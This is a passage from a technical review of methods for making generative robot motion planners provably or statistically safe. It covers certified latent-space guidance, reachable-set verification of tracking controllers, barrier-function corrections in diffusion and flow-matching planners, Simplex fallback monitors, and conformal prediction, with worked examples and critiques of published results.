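In the toy example, the search ends at (0.25, 0). In a box with half-width ε around that point, the smallest clearance margin is 0.4 − 0.4ε and the smallest dock margin is 0.4 − 0.2ε. Both are positive when ε is below 1, so the box can grow until z1 runs from about −0.75 to 1.25 and z2 from about −1 to 1. An ordinary draw lands in this box with probability 0.46. The certified planner therefore excludes the 26% of plans that violate the formula, but also another 28% that satisfy it.

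For the verification step, Giacomarra and colleagues attach the formula to the generator and treat the two as one network. This network outputs 1 if the plan satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so a lower bound of 1 on its output over a box certifies that every plan generated from that box satisfies the formula. They use CROWN bounds from auto_LiRPA because plain interval bounds were too loose to be useful.

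When a formula contains "eventually", a verifier may need to track the latent input through both the planner and the formula. Suppose the margin for being at the dock is 0.1 + z at step 3 and 0.1 − z at step 4, where the latent input z lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each margin can fall to −0.4, so neither step alone guarantees arrival. But the two margins always average 0.1, so at least one is positive and every plan is at the dock at step 3 or step 4. A verifier that computes a separate range for each planned point before evaluating the formula would miss this.

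To sample from the finished set, the program picks box i with probability p(Bi)/p(B), then draws each coordinate from a standard normal distribution truncated to that box's range. Every draw lands in a certified box, so none has to be rejected and repeated. The coordinates of z are independent, so p(Bi) is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. The boxes do not overlap, so p(B) is the sum of the p(Bi).

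### Four planning tasks

Giacomarra and colleagues trained their planners on paths from probabilistic road maps, a classical method that connects random collision-free points into a network and searches it for a route. In the U-shaped maze, plans must stay inside the arena and clear of the dividing wall. At the crossroads, they must stay on the road and end in the left exit. In the obstacle field, they must avoid four obstacles and end within one unit of the goal. The drone over the city must avoid five groups of buildings. The GAN planners produce 24 points for the maze, 23 for the crossroads, 15 for the obstacle field and 30 for the drone.

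The table adds the guided, certified and diffusion results to the GAN ratios given earlier. Each figure is an acceptance ratio, the share of samples that satisfied the formula.

| Task | GAN: original | Guided | Certified | Diffusion: original | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Crossroads | 0.27 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
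| Obstacles | 0.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| City | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

The certified ratios must be 1.00 if the verifier is sound, so they are mainly a check on the implementation. The guided ratios show how often a search with no proof fails, which is up to 44% of the time for diffusion in the obstacle field.

The GAN and diffusion figures are not directly comparable. To keep verification feasible, the researchers gave the diffusion models only six denoising steps and, in the maze and crossroads tasks, slightly shorter paths. They also loosened the formulas so that guidance could reach positive robustness. Even with these changes, the diffusion models could not handle the city task. A diffusion model's latent input has as many coordinates as its output, 90 for 30 points in three dimensions, and the model needed more denoising steps to produce good paths. A GAN's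 latent dimension does not have to match its output's, and the researchers set it to the length of the path.

One iteration of verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and about 120 minutes for a diffusion model. If each widening of a box takes one iteration, growing a box from a half-width of 0.01 to 0.5 requires 98 iterations. One box would then take more than three hours for a GAN and more than eight days for a diffusion model. The program can grow different boxes in parallel, and the experiments allowed up to 20 boxes for each GAN and 5 for each diffusion model.

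After this preparation, the certified GAN produced 200 plans in about half a second and the certified diffusion model in 2 seconds. Ordinary guidance took around 20 minutes with the GAN and around 60 with the diffusion model, because it runs a new search for every plan.

### How much of the latent space do the boxes hold?

The toy planner kept nearly half of its original probability, but it had only two latent coordinates, whereas the maze GAN has 24. A box centred at zero with the same half-width in every coordinate contains the following share of a 24-dimensional standard normal distribution.

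| Half-width | Probability per coordinate | Probability of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

These are best cases, because the density is highest at zero and a box of the same size anywhere else holds less probability. Even 20 boxes with half-width 0.5 would hold at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ in total. The last row matches the 8% of ordinary samples that met the maze requirement, so it shows roughly how wide a single box would have to be to hold as much probability as all the satisfying latent inputs together.

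The algorithm computes p(B), but the paper reports neither its value nor the final box widths for any task. Readers therefore can't tell whether a certified planner keeps a tenth of its satisfying plans or less than a billionth.

Boxes that cover a small share of the latent space could still give varied plans, since a network could map a small box to many different paths. But Giacomarra and colleagues expect neighbouring latent inputs in their certified regions to give similar plans. If so, most of the variety has to come from having boxes in different places. They describe the variety of the certified GAN plans as good, based on plotted paths. For diffusion, the gradient search kept returning to the same regions.

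Keeping relative likelihoods can reduce the variety further. The sampler picks boxes in proportion to their probability, which rises steeply with width in 24 dimensions. Take two small boxes in equally likely parts of the latent space, one with a half-width of 0.10 and the other with 0.12. The wider box holds about 1.2²⁴ ≈ 80 times as much probability, so the planner would use it for almost 99% of its plans. If the narrower box held the routes to the left of a pillar and the wider one held those to the right, the robot would hardly ever go left. The owner could give both boxes equal weight without weakening the proof, but that would break the second condition.

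As evidence that the certified samples still represent the original distribution, the paper reports how likely their latent inputs are under p, as a sum of log-densities over 200 samples. In the city, the original GAN scored −8,531, the certified one −9,469 and guidance −14,153. So guidance drifted far into the tails there, and certification largely avoided this, presumably because unlikely boxes get few draws. The paper concludes that certified samples are at least as likely as guided ones, which is true of the GANs, but in all three diffusion tasks the certified samples scored lower. The measure also doesn't capture coverage. A planner that returned the same plan 200 times, from one typical latent input, would score about as well as the original.

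### Is a proof better than checking each plan?

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to meet both conditions of the certified guidance problem: generate a plan with the original planner, evaluate the formula on it, and try again if the formula is false. Evaluating the formula on one finished plan takes only a few comparisons, like those in the five-point table. The accepted plans follow the original distribution restricted to the largest satisfying set, so this method excludes no satisfying plan.

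Giacomarra and colleagues point out that rejecting every sample outside their box B would be very inefficient if B has low probability. The largest satisfying set, however, is not small in these tasks, as the original planners' acceptance ratios show. In the paper's timings, the original planners took 15 milliseconds per satisfying plan for GANs and 75 for diffusion models, averaged over 200 plans. The certified planners took 2.5 and 10 milliseconds. At that rate, it takes about 9,600 GAN plans or 110,000 diffusion plans to make up the time spent on a single iteration of verification, and growing a box takes many iterations.

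The case for certified guidance is stronger when planning time is short or satisfying plans are rare. With an acceptance ratio of 0.08, rejection sampling has a 1.5% chance of failing 50 times in a row, while a certified planner succeeds on its first draw. If only one plan in a million satisfied the formula, rejection sampling would need a million draws on average, while a certified planner would still need one, provided the gradient search had found somewhere to put a box. From the boxes, the researchers could also tell which parts of the latent space produce left turns at the crossroads and which produce right turns.

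Rejection sampling works much better when conditions change. The certificate holds for only one y, so a new starting point requires repeating the search and the verification. Certifying a hundred starting points separately would not cover the points between them. A verifier could in principle treat y as another input with its own range, but the larger input region would loosen the bounds.

For that fixed y, the proof covers every latent input in the boxes, which is slightly stronger than "probability one". It covers the planned points but not the robot's motion between or after them. It also applies only to the formula as written. In the city task, the paper says the drone should not climb too high, but the printed formula only mentions the buildings, so a plan that flew far above the city would satisfy it.

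### Work since 2025

Later research appears to have pursued other approaches instead of certifying larger parts of the latent space. Bonin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on certified guidance, kept the latent search but dropped the verifier. This let them use a diffusion model with 100 denoising steps that generates the movements of every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a traffic scene. They search for dangerous scenes, which engineers can use to test self-driving software. In three scenarios, the share of generated scenes that satisfied the target formula rose from about 13.6% to 100%. The algorithm checks each scene and restarts from a new latent input if the scene doesn't satisfy the formula, so the 100% comes from this check, as in rejection sampling.

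Guidance can also be used for groups of robots. In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model on single-robot paths and use STL gradients to steer every robot's plan at the same time. Each robot can have its own formula, and a plan takes about a second. They write that earlier attempts to guide generative planners directly with STL often had only moderate success, even with one robot. Their method adds the predicted behaviour of the robots' controllers to the guidance, but it does not prove that the resulting plans satisfy the formulas.

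Other researchers do offer proofs, using barrier functions during sampling. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) surrounds the sample with a "safety tube", which is loose at the start, when the sample is noise, and tightens until it matches the safe set at the end. At every step, the program solves a small quadratic program to find the smallest correction that keeps the sample inside the tube. This deals with Yang and colleagues' objection to SafeDiffuser that generation starts outside the safe set. *SafeFlowMatcher* instead generates a complete candidate path before correcting it.

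These methods correct each sample during generation, so they need no certified boxes and work with existing pre-trained models. However, *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* points out that the constraints in such barrier-based methods hold only when each quadratic program has a solution. A barrier function also describes a region to stay in, which suits "always keep 1 m from people" better than "eventually reach the dock". Certified guidance, by contrast, works with any STL formula that the verifier can bound.

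A weaker guarantee is available for guidance itself. *Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning* bounds the difference between ideal guidance and the approximations planners use in practice. It uses that bound to derive a probability of meeting the constraints, so some chance of failure remains.

For planners with millions of parameters, Nath and colleagues verify a small neural controller that follows the planner's output, rather than the planner itself.

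## Can a planner too large to verify still be used safely?

SaGe-MP, a method by Nath and colleagues, verifies only the tracking controller, which has at most 100 neurons. This controller compares the robot's state with the plan and issues the commands. Other researchers also leave the planner unverified, but correct each plan as the planner generates it.

### Verifying the controller

The software first samples one plan and fixes it, so the plan becomes a list of constants p(1), …, p(K). At each step, the controller π receives the differences between the next N planned points and the current state x(k). The robot then moves to

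x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(p(k+1) − x(k), …, p(k+N) − x(k)), w(k))

where f stands for the equations of motion and w(k) is a disturbance within a known bound, such as wheel slip. In most of the experiments, the controller has two hidden layers of eight neurons. It can be this small because the plan already contains the route, and the controller only has to correct local errors. Nath and colleagues train it in simulation, penalising distance from the plan and violations of the robot's limits, and then use the same controller for many plans.

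For the proof, they join K copies of this step into one large function. Its inputs are the starting state and the K disturbances, each confined to a box. The bound-propagation tool auto_LiRPA computes linear bounds on the state after every step. These give a box for each step that contains every state the modelled robot can reach at that step. Bounding the whole run at once gives tighter boxes than restarting from a box after each step, because the bounds include how later states depend on the starting state.

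The last check is whether every box lies in the safe region and the final box lies in the goal area. If so, the robot reaches its goal safely from every start and under every disturbance within the bounds. The delivery robot in the hall would pass, because its controller keeps it within 0.1 m of a plan that has 0.3 m to spare.

Nath and colleagues applied the method to three simulated systems, each over 100 steps. One of the planners was a neural ODE, which learns a velocity field and follows it from the starting state.

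| System | Planners | Time to compute reachable sets |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Neural ODE | 101 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane, 6 state variables | Diffusion, flow matching, neural ODE | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions, 12 state variables | Diffusion | 2,153 s |

The last figure is 36 minutes of computation for five seconds of flight, so this verification has to happen before the robot sets off. For the first two systems, the researchers replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained on simulated motion, which roughly halved the time. The proof then applies to the learned network, and it carries over to a real robot only if the disturbance bound also covers the network's errors.

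Two comparisons support the choice of a small controller and a formal verifier. With a neural ODE planner of three 256-neuron layers in the loop, the computed reachable set grew without limit, even though the simulated paths stayed close together. In another test, a million random simulations of a quadcopter found only seven collisions, while the reachable set overlapped the obstacle immediately. Because the set is an over-approximation, only the seven simulated collisions confirm that a violation is possible, although Nath and colleagues say the overlap certifies it.

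### A library of verified runs

A robot that always tracks the same plan loses the variety that a generative planner offers. Nath and colleagues therefore build a library by sampling plans, discarding those that collide or whose reachable sets fail the check, and storing the rest. During operation, the planner produces a new plan, but the robot never executes it. Instead, the robot tracks the stored plan with the smallest sum of squared distances to the new one.

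They also derive how many samples the library needs for the robot to move much as it would have under the new plan. Suppose the planner has probability p of producing a plan within distance δ of the new one, and every plan that close would pass verification. After C independent samples, the library contains such a plan with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). To make this probability at least 1 − α, it is enough to take

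C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

Setting p = 0.05 and α = 0.05 requires 60 samples. The theorem assumes no disturbances and sets δ = ε/L, where ε is the allowed difference in motion and L bounds how strongly the motion responds to a change of plan.

Nobody knows p, and it could be tiny. A plan for the planar quadcopter contains 600 numbers, all of which have to be close. If p were one in a million, the bound would require about three million samples. A small library may still do well in practice. In one test, the planner produced routes above and below an obstacle, and two stored plans were enough to imitate it well. The bound concerns only how well the library imitates the planner, since every stored run is safe however small the library is.

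The safety comparison between the library and the planners' raw output used a fixed set of starting states. Of 126 diffusion plans, 78.5% were safe when the quadcopter executed them without feedback, and 94.4% with the tracking controller. For 108 flow-matching plans, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5%. When a vision-language model planned for the wheeled robot, only 16% of 50 tracked plans were safe. For verified plans, the proof covers the whole starting set in all three cases. Part of this improvement comes from selection, because the library contains only plans that passed verification.

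In the hardware test, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned paths for a wheeled robot from a picture of the scene and a written instruction. One path led straight through free space, and another crossed a food item while avoiding other objects. The robot stayed inside the computed reachable sets, although its controller was trained only on neural ODE plans. This result is encouraging evidence about the model of the robot, but a few runs cannot establish that the disturbance bound always holds.

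The published algorithm always tracks the stored plan nearest to the new one, however far away it is. If the new plan passes a pillar on the left and the library only contains routes on the right, the robot goes right, and the proof still applies. If the robot starts outside every verified starting box, or a new obstacle blocks every stored run, there is no proof. The program could detect that every stored run is blocked, since checking stored reachable sets against new obstacles took about 0.12 seconds. It would then need a separately verified manoeuvre, such as stopping.

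### How a barrier function works

The second approach is to correct the plan during generation, using a barrier function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a system whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under a command u, h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some available command satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets h fall quickly when h is large, but not at all when h is zero. A system that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays there.

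Suppose the delivery robot drives straight towards a person at a speed v that it can change instantly. With h = d − 1 and α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes

v ≤ 0.5(d − 1)

The robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 3 m from the person and up to 0.5 m/s at 2 m, and it must stop at 1 m. If the planner requests 0.8 m/s at a distance of 2 m, the program replaces this with 0.5 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. With several commands and constraints, finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.

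Real robots cannot change speed instantly. A robot moving at 1 m/s at a distance of 1.1 m will break the limit even if it brakes at once, so its barrier function has to include speed as well as distance. Finding a valid function for complicated dynamics is hard, and some researchers train a neural network to act as one. When Nath and colleagues tested such a network on the wheeled robot, only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. They attribute the failures to training that typically enforces the inequality only at sampled states.

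### Applying barriers to noise

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the barrier inequality over time measured through denoising instead of physical time. Denoising moves each planned point from a random position towards its final one. The paper models this movement as dx/dt = u, where t measures progress through denoising and u can point in any direction. At every step, a quadratic program finds the u closest to the diffusion model's own movement that satisfies the inequality.

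An ordinary barrier keeps a system in the safe region if it starts there, but many of these points start in the forbidden region. Suppose a point starts with h = −0.6, meaning 0.4 m from a person, and generation runs from time 0 to time 1. The table shows the slowest escape that each of three inequalities permits.

| Time | dh/dt ≥ −2h | dh/dt ≥ 2√\|h\| | dh/dt ≥ −2h/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
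| 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.006 |
| 1 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The first inequality is an ordinary barrier with a linear α. It reduces the violation exponentially but does not guarantee that the point ever reaches the safe region. Xiao and colleagues claim that their basic method reaches it in finite time "with almost probability 1", but for a linear α their proof relies on this exponential bound. Yang and colleagues' objection about starting from noise therefore has some merit here. It does not apply to another SafeDiffuser variant, which starts with a requirement loose enough for the noise to satisfy and gradually tightens it to the real one.

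*SafeFlowMatcher* uses an inequality of the second kind, which forces the point into the safe region by a time that engineers can calculate in advance, √0.6 ≈ 0.77 in this example. *Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the third kind in its planner, SafeFlow. The required push grows without limit as generation ends, so any remaining violation shrinks to zero.

*UniConFlow*, Yang and colleagues' planner, limits how far a plan can violate each constraint and lowers that ceiling to zero by the end of generation. If the ceiling starts well above the initial violation, the model can generate freely for a while before the correction takes effect. Yang and colleagues argue that correcting from the start, as SafeFlow does, risks pushing plans away from the training data. In their pendulum test, however, the ceilings for the safety and torque limits started at the initial violation,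 so there was no period of free generation for any limit already broken.

All of these proofs assume that generation is continuous, but real software computes it in finite steps, so small violations can remain. Yang and colleagues add slack variables that keep the quadratic program solvable when constraints conflict, but they must then also assume that the slack stays bounded.

### Trapped waypoints

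A plan can satisfy the barrier at every point and still lead the robot into an obstacle. Early in generation, the points of a future path lie scattered across the map. Suppose one of them is to the left of a pillar, but the finished path should pass to the right of it. The model pulls the point to the right, and the barrier stops it at the pillar's edge. If the pull is directly towards the pillar, nothing moves the point sideways around it, so the point stays there. The finished plan then has one point on the left of the pillar and the next on the right, and a robot driving straight between them would hit the pillar.

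The *SafeFlowMatcher* experiments count a plan as trapped if two consecutive points are further apart than a set threshold. The table gives results from 100 trials in a maze with two obstacles. A higher score means better planning performance.

| Method | Lowest barrier value | Trap rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no barrier | −0.825 | 0% | 1.57 |
| SafeDiffuser, basic | 0.010 | 100% | 1.44 |
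| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 72% | 1.44 |
| SafeDiffuser, tightening requirement | −0.003 | 69% | 1.51 |
| Flow matching, basic barrier throughout | 0.010 | 100% | 1.14 |
| SafeFlowMatcher without relaxation | 0.010 | 2% | 1.62 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 0% | 1.63 |

The basic SafeDiffuser kept every point clear of the obstacles but produced a broken path every time. Xiao and colleagues knew about this problem and proposed two remedies. One relaxes the inequality early on so that points can still cross an obstacle, and the other tightens the requirement over time. In these trials, both remedies helped but left about 70% of plans trapped.

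SafeFlowMatcher avoids most traps by applying the barrier only to a complete path, which it usually generates in a single step. The correction follows the learned velocity field at gradually decreasing strength. The points already lie in roughly the right order when the barrier takes effect, so few of them need to cross an obstacle. This seems to explain most of the improvement in the table, where the trap rate for flow matching without any relaxation fell from 100% to 2% when a path was predicted first.

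The same design also saves time. With 256 correction steps, SafeFlowMatcher takes about 1.2 seconds per plan, the same as SafeDiffuser, but it still works with four steps, which take 0.023 seconds. SafeDiffuser's original implementation was much slower. Xiao and colleagues report 0.106 seconds per denoising step in their maze, or about 27 seconds over 256 steps, compared with 0.007 seconds per step without the barrier. The *SafeFlowMatcher* experiments use a formula for the correction instead of a general solver.

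Published safety figures for SafeDiffuser vary so much that they are weak evidence of how safe the method is in general. Dai and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of a simple navigation task and found that 5% to 16% of SafeDiffuser's plans avoided the obstacles, depending on the variant, compared with 100% for SafeFlow. They attribute this to the randomness of diffusion and the use of a conventional barrier, but both were also present in the maze trials, where SafeDiffuser's basic and relaxed variants kept every point safe. The tasks differed, and each team ran its competitor's method itself, so the settings may account for much of the gap. The evidence that SafeFlow's barrier improves safety is clearer. The same flow-matching model was safe in 11% of trials without the barrier and 100% with it, while the time per plan rose from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds.

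### Does the guarantee cover the motion?

The barrier in these planners acts on points that can move in any direction, which a robot cannot do. *CoBL-Diffusion* (2024) notes that SafeDiffuser's guarantee concerns the denoising process, whereas its own barriers apply to physical time. In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a gap between planning and control and suggest a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions.

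| Method | What the proof covers | Intermediate samples | Equations of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDiffuser | Points of the finished plan | Safe from some denoising step onwards | None |
| SafeFlow | Points of the finished plan | May be unsafe until the end | None |
| SafeFlowMatcher | Points of the corrected plan | First path unrestricted, correction safe from a calculable time | None |
| UniConFlow | Planned states and commands | May be unsafe until the end | Known exactly, no disturbances |
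| SaGe-MP | Executed motion at each time step | Not relevant | Known, with bounded disturbances |

UniConFlow generates commands together with states, so it can also enforce the equations of motion and the motors' limits during generation. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated racing car that had to avoid obstacles on a section of the Nürburgring. SafeFlow's planned positions were safe in every trial, but no run was safe when the simulated car executed the planned commands. UniConFlow's plans always met all the requirements, while SafeFlow and the other generative planners tested never produced a plan that did.

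That perfect result depends on both the barrier and a loop that runs after generation, in which the program searches for better commands, simulates the car, and repeats until no constraint is violated. A finished plan is therefore valid because it has passed a check, as in rejection sampling. The printed algorithm sets no limit on the number of repetitions, so the proof does not bound the time needed to produce a plan. The real car can also leave the verified path if its tyres slip while it executes the commands without feedback.

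*D-SafeMPC* (Sayar, Daş and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the robot's dynamics earlier. At every denoising step, a model predictive controller, which optimises commands over a short horizon using a model of the robot, refines the trajectory. The paper reports better safety and more completed tasks than earlier methods in four simulated scenarios with a robot arm, and also tests the method on a real arm.

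### A simple controller in reserve

An older approach, the Simplex architecture, pairs an unverifiable planner with a simple controller that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which of the two drives the robot, and it leaves the planner in control as long as the simple controller could still take over safely at the next check. The proof covers the monitor and the simple controller, so it holds regardless of the planner's size or output.

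For the delivery robot, the fallback could be to brake. Suppose the robot drives at up to 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. Before the next check the robot can travel 0.5 m, and braking takes another 0.5 m. The monitor must therefore brake now unless the nearest person is at least 2 m away:

d − 1 ≥ 0.5v + v²/2 = 1 m, for v = 1 m/s

This rule keeps the robot 1 m from anyone who stands still. If people can walk towards it, the monitor needs a larger margin.

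The rule also stops the robot unnecessarily. In the five-point plan through the hall, the robot passes a person with at least 1.3 m of clearance. If the points are one second apart, the robot drives at about 1 m/s and is 1.9 m from the person at the second point, so the monitor brakes. It brakes because the rule assumes that the robot might head straight for the person, even though the plan takes it past them. At 1.3 m the same rule permits about 0.42 m/s, so a monitor that limits speed instead of braking to a stop would let the robot pass at less than half its normal speed.

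A more precise monitor could predict the braking path along the hall. It would let the robot continue at full speed, because the robot can stop before the third point, more than 1.3 m from the person. But that prediction needs a model of how the robot steers and brakes, and the proof has to include the model's error bounds. The reachable sets of Nath and colleagues could serve this purpose if they are ready in time.

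Needless interventions can outnumber necessary ones. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches it but also rejects 5% of the safe plans. Out of 1,000 plans, it intervenes about 51 times, and about 50 of those are needless. Improving the planner barely changes this number, because nearly all the interventions happen because the monitor's bounds are loose.

The fallback has to be safe wherever it takes over. Braking works for a slow indoor robot, but a quadcopter falls if it cuts its motors, so it needs a verified way to hover or land. Stopping the robot also helps meet only the safety requirement. If the monitor halts the delivery robot at every busy doorway, the robot keeps its distance from people but may never reach the dock.

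## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of trials?

The proofs in the previous sections depend on a model, such as a bound on wheel slip or the assumption that people stand still, but nobody has an equation for how a person walks through a building. Engineers can instead run the whole robot many times and calculate what the results imply about future runs. This works for a planner of any size because the calculation uses only the outcomes.

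### Counting failures

Suppose the delivery robot completes 300 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would do this with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A robot that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence, n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

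Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At one minute each, that is almost six years of continuous driving. Aviation authorities set even stricter targets for an aircraft's worst failures. A single failure during testing raises the number of runs needed to claim a rate below 1% from 300 to 473.

The same calculation shows how far the true failure rate could exceed the published one. The guided policy of Zoellner and colleagues tilted the can too far in 2 of 50 runs, or 4%, but the true rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Guidance still clearly helped, since the rate without it was 84%. Nath and colleagues found seven collisions in a million quadcopter simulations, which puts the collision rate below about 13 in a million.

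These bounds require independent runs drawn from the same distribution as the robot's future work. Driving past the same person in the same spot 300 times reveals little about other people, and a bound from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. Engineers also have to choose the planner before the test. If they test 20 versions that each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one completes 300 clean runs is 63%. *Science of Safe AI* states that testing provides no formal guarantees. That is right for hand-picked tests but too strong for random tests that meet these conditions.

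The latent input of a generative planner meets these conditions exactly, because engineers can draw as many independent samples as they like from a known distribution. Giacomarra and colleagues report a ratio of 1.00 for their guided GAN in the maze. If this means that all 200 plans satisfied the formula, the guided planner satisfies it at least 98.5% of the time in that maze, at 95% confidence. However, this bound adds little, because rejection sampling already removes plans that violate the formula. Trials are more useful for things that nobody can check before the robot moves, such as how its wheels will slip or where people will walk.

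### Split conformal prediction

Counting failures uses only whether each run passed. Conformal prediction also uses the size of the errors to produce a margin that the planner can add to its plans. Suppose the delivery robot has a network that predicts where a person will be one second from now. Split conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Engineers train the predictor on some recorded runs, then leave it unchanged.
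2. They apply it to k other runs, called calibration runs, and give each run a score. Here the score is the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the permitted chance of error and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C.
4. For the next run, they claim that the person will be within C of the predicted position.

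With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so C is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee is

Pr(new score ≤ C) ≥ 0.95

The proof assumes only that the 100 scores (99 old and one new) are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, and at 95 of those ranks it is no larger than C. The proof does not depend on how the network works, though a poor predictor produces a larger C.

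If C is 0.4 m, the robot can plan to stay at least 1.4 m from the person's predicted position. It will then be at least 1 m from the person with probability at least 95%.

That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. About one in 20 sets of 99 runs produces a C that covers fewer than 91% of future runs. Engineers who want a claim about their own set have to add a confidence level, such as "with 95% confidence, C covers at least 95% of future runs". If they use the largest score as C, that example takes 59 runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The calculation is the same as for 59 runs without a failure.

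### Covering every step of a plan

The robot has to avoid people at every step of its plan. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) divides δ equally among the steps. With 20 steps and δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.0025, and the chance of an error at one or more steps is at most the sum, 0.05.

This needs more data because the rank is now ⌈(k + 1) × 0.9975⌉, which can be no larger than k, the number of scores. So (k + 1) × 0.0025 must be at least 1, which means k must be at least 399. With 399 runs, C is the largest error. With 99 runs, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 scores. The method treats the 100th score as infinite, so no plan keeps far enough away.

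Dividing δ also tends to make the margins wider than necessary, because errors at neighbouring steps often occur in the same runs and the sum counts them separately. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated on 2,000 trajectories from a simulated crowd of three pedestrians, with a target coverage of 95%. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed within the margins at every step.

A better solution is to give each run a single score. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use the largest error in the run, after dividing each error by a typical size σ for that step:

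R = max over t of (error at step t) / σ(t)

The margin at step t is then C·σ(t), and 99 runs are again enough. Without the division, the large errors of distant predictions would also determine the margin for the next step. *Scalable Safe Long-Horizon Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Tonkens, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead uses functions called copulas to model how errors at different steps depend on each other.

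### Scoring a whole trajectory

The score can be the STL robustness of the whole executed trajectory instead of a prediction error, with the sign reversed so that a high score is bad. Engineers sort the robustness values of the 99 calibration runs and take the fifth smallest. The next run will be at least that robust with probability at least 95%.

Suppose the delivery robot has to stay at least 1 m from people and get within 0.5 m of the dock by a fixed time, and the fifth smallest robustness is 0.12. Then, with probability at least 95%, the next run satisfies both requirements with 0.12 m to spare. If the fifth smallest robustness is −0.05 instead, there is no such guarantee for the original formula, but there is one for a weaker formula. For example, relaxing the limits to 0.9 m from people and 0.6 m from the dock raises every robustness value by 0.1, so the fifth smallest becomes 0.05.

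One number covers the "always" and the "eventually" together. The required number of runs does not grow with the length of the trajectory, although each run takes longer. Nath and colleagues object that simulation-based methods need many more samples over long horizons, but they are referring to methods that estimate reachable sets. Because every run is finite, the method cannot certify the charger requirement.

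### Experiments with pedestrians and diffusion models

Lindemann and colleagues put conformal margins into a model predictive controller that replans at every step. They tested it in the CARLA driving simulator, where a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs, which gives a binomial upper bound of 4.7% on the violation rate, just below the 5% target.

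The experiment departed from the theorem's conditions, so the theorem supports the result less than the test does. The car made 60 planning steps, but the researchers divided δ by 30 because calibration data were limited, so the chances of error over the whole run add up to 10%. For each look-ahead time, they also used the smallest margin they had calculated at any point in the run. The theorem also assumes that the controller finds a valid plan at every step. To ensure this in CARLA, the researchers let the controller violate the distance constraint with a penalty.

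Replanning is important because the margins grow the further ahead the planner looks. When the whole 30-second crossing was planned in advance, the margins left no valid plan. In the simpler crowd, planning in advance was possible, but the average cost, which penalised speed, was 414, compared with 367 with replanning.

In *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to a diffusion planner. During training, they penalised the 90th percentile of the distance between generated and expert trajectories. After training, they calibrated an interval for the reward of a new plan. In three simulated mazes, the mean reward was 2% to 6% higher than for the original planner. The interval narrowed from 25.4 to 21.7 in the small maze, widened slightly in the medium one and hardly changed in the large one.

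This interval describes reward and does not guarantee safety. As printed, it runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it should contain about 80% of new rewards, although the paper defines it as containing 90%. In two of the mazes, the mean reward falls below the interval. A few very low-scoring runs can cause this, and the interval excludes those runs, which matter most for safety.

### When people react to the robot

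The guarantee can fail if new runs differ systematically from the calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions do not change how people move. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives cautiously.

Suppose engineers record people while the delivery robot moves slowly through the hall, and find a margin of C = 0.4 m. Because this margin is small, the planner chooses a faster route that passes closer to people. Some of them now stop or jump aside, and end up 0.9 m from where the network predicted. Recalibrating on these runs gives a larger C, so the robot slows down and people's behaviour changes again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

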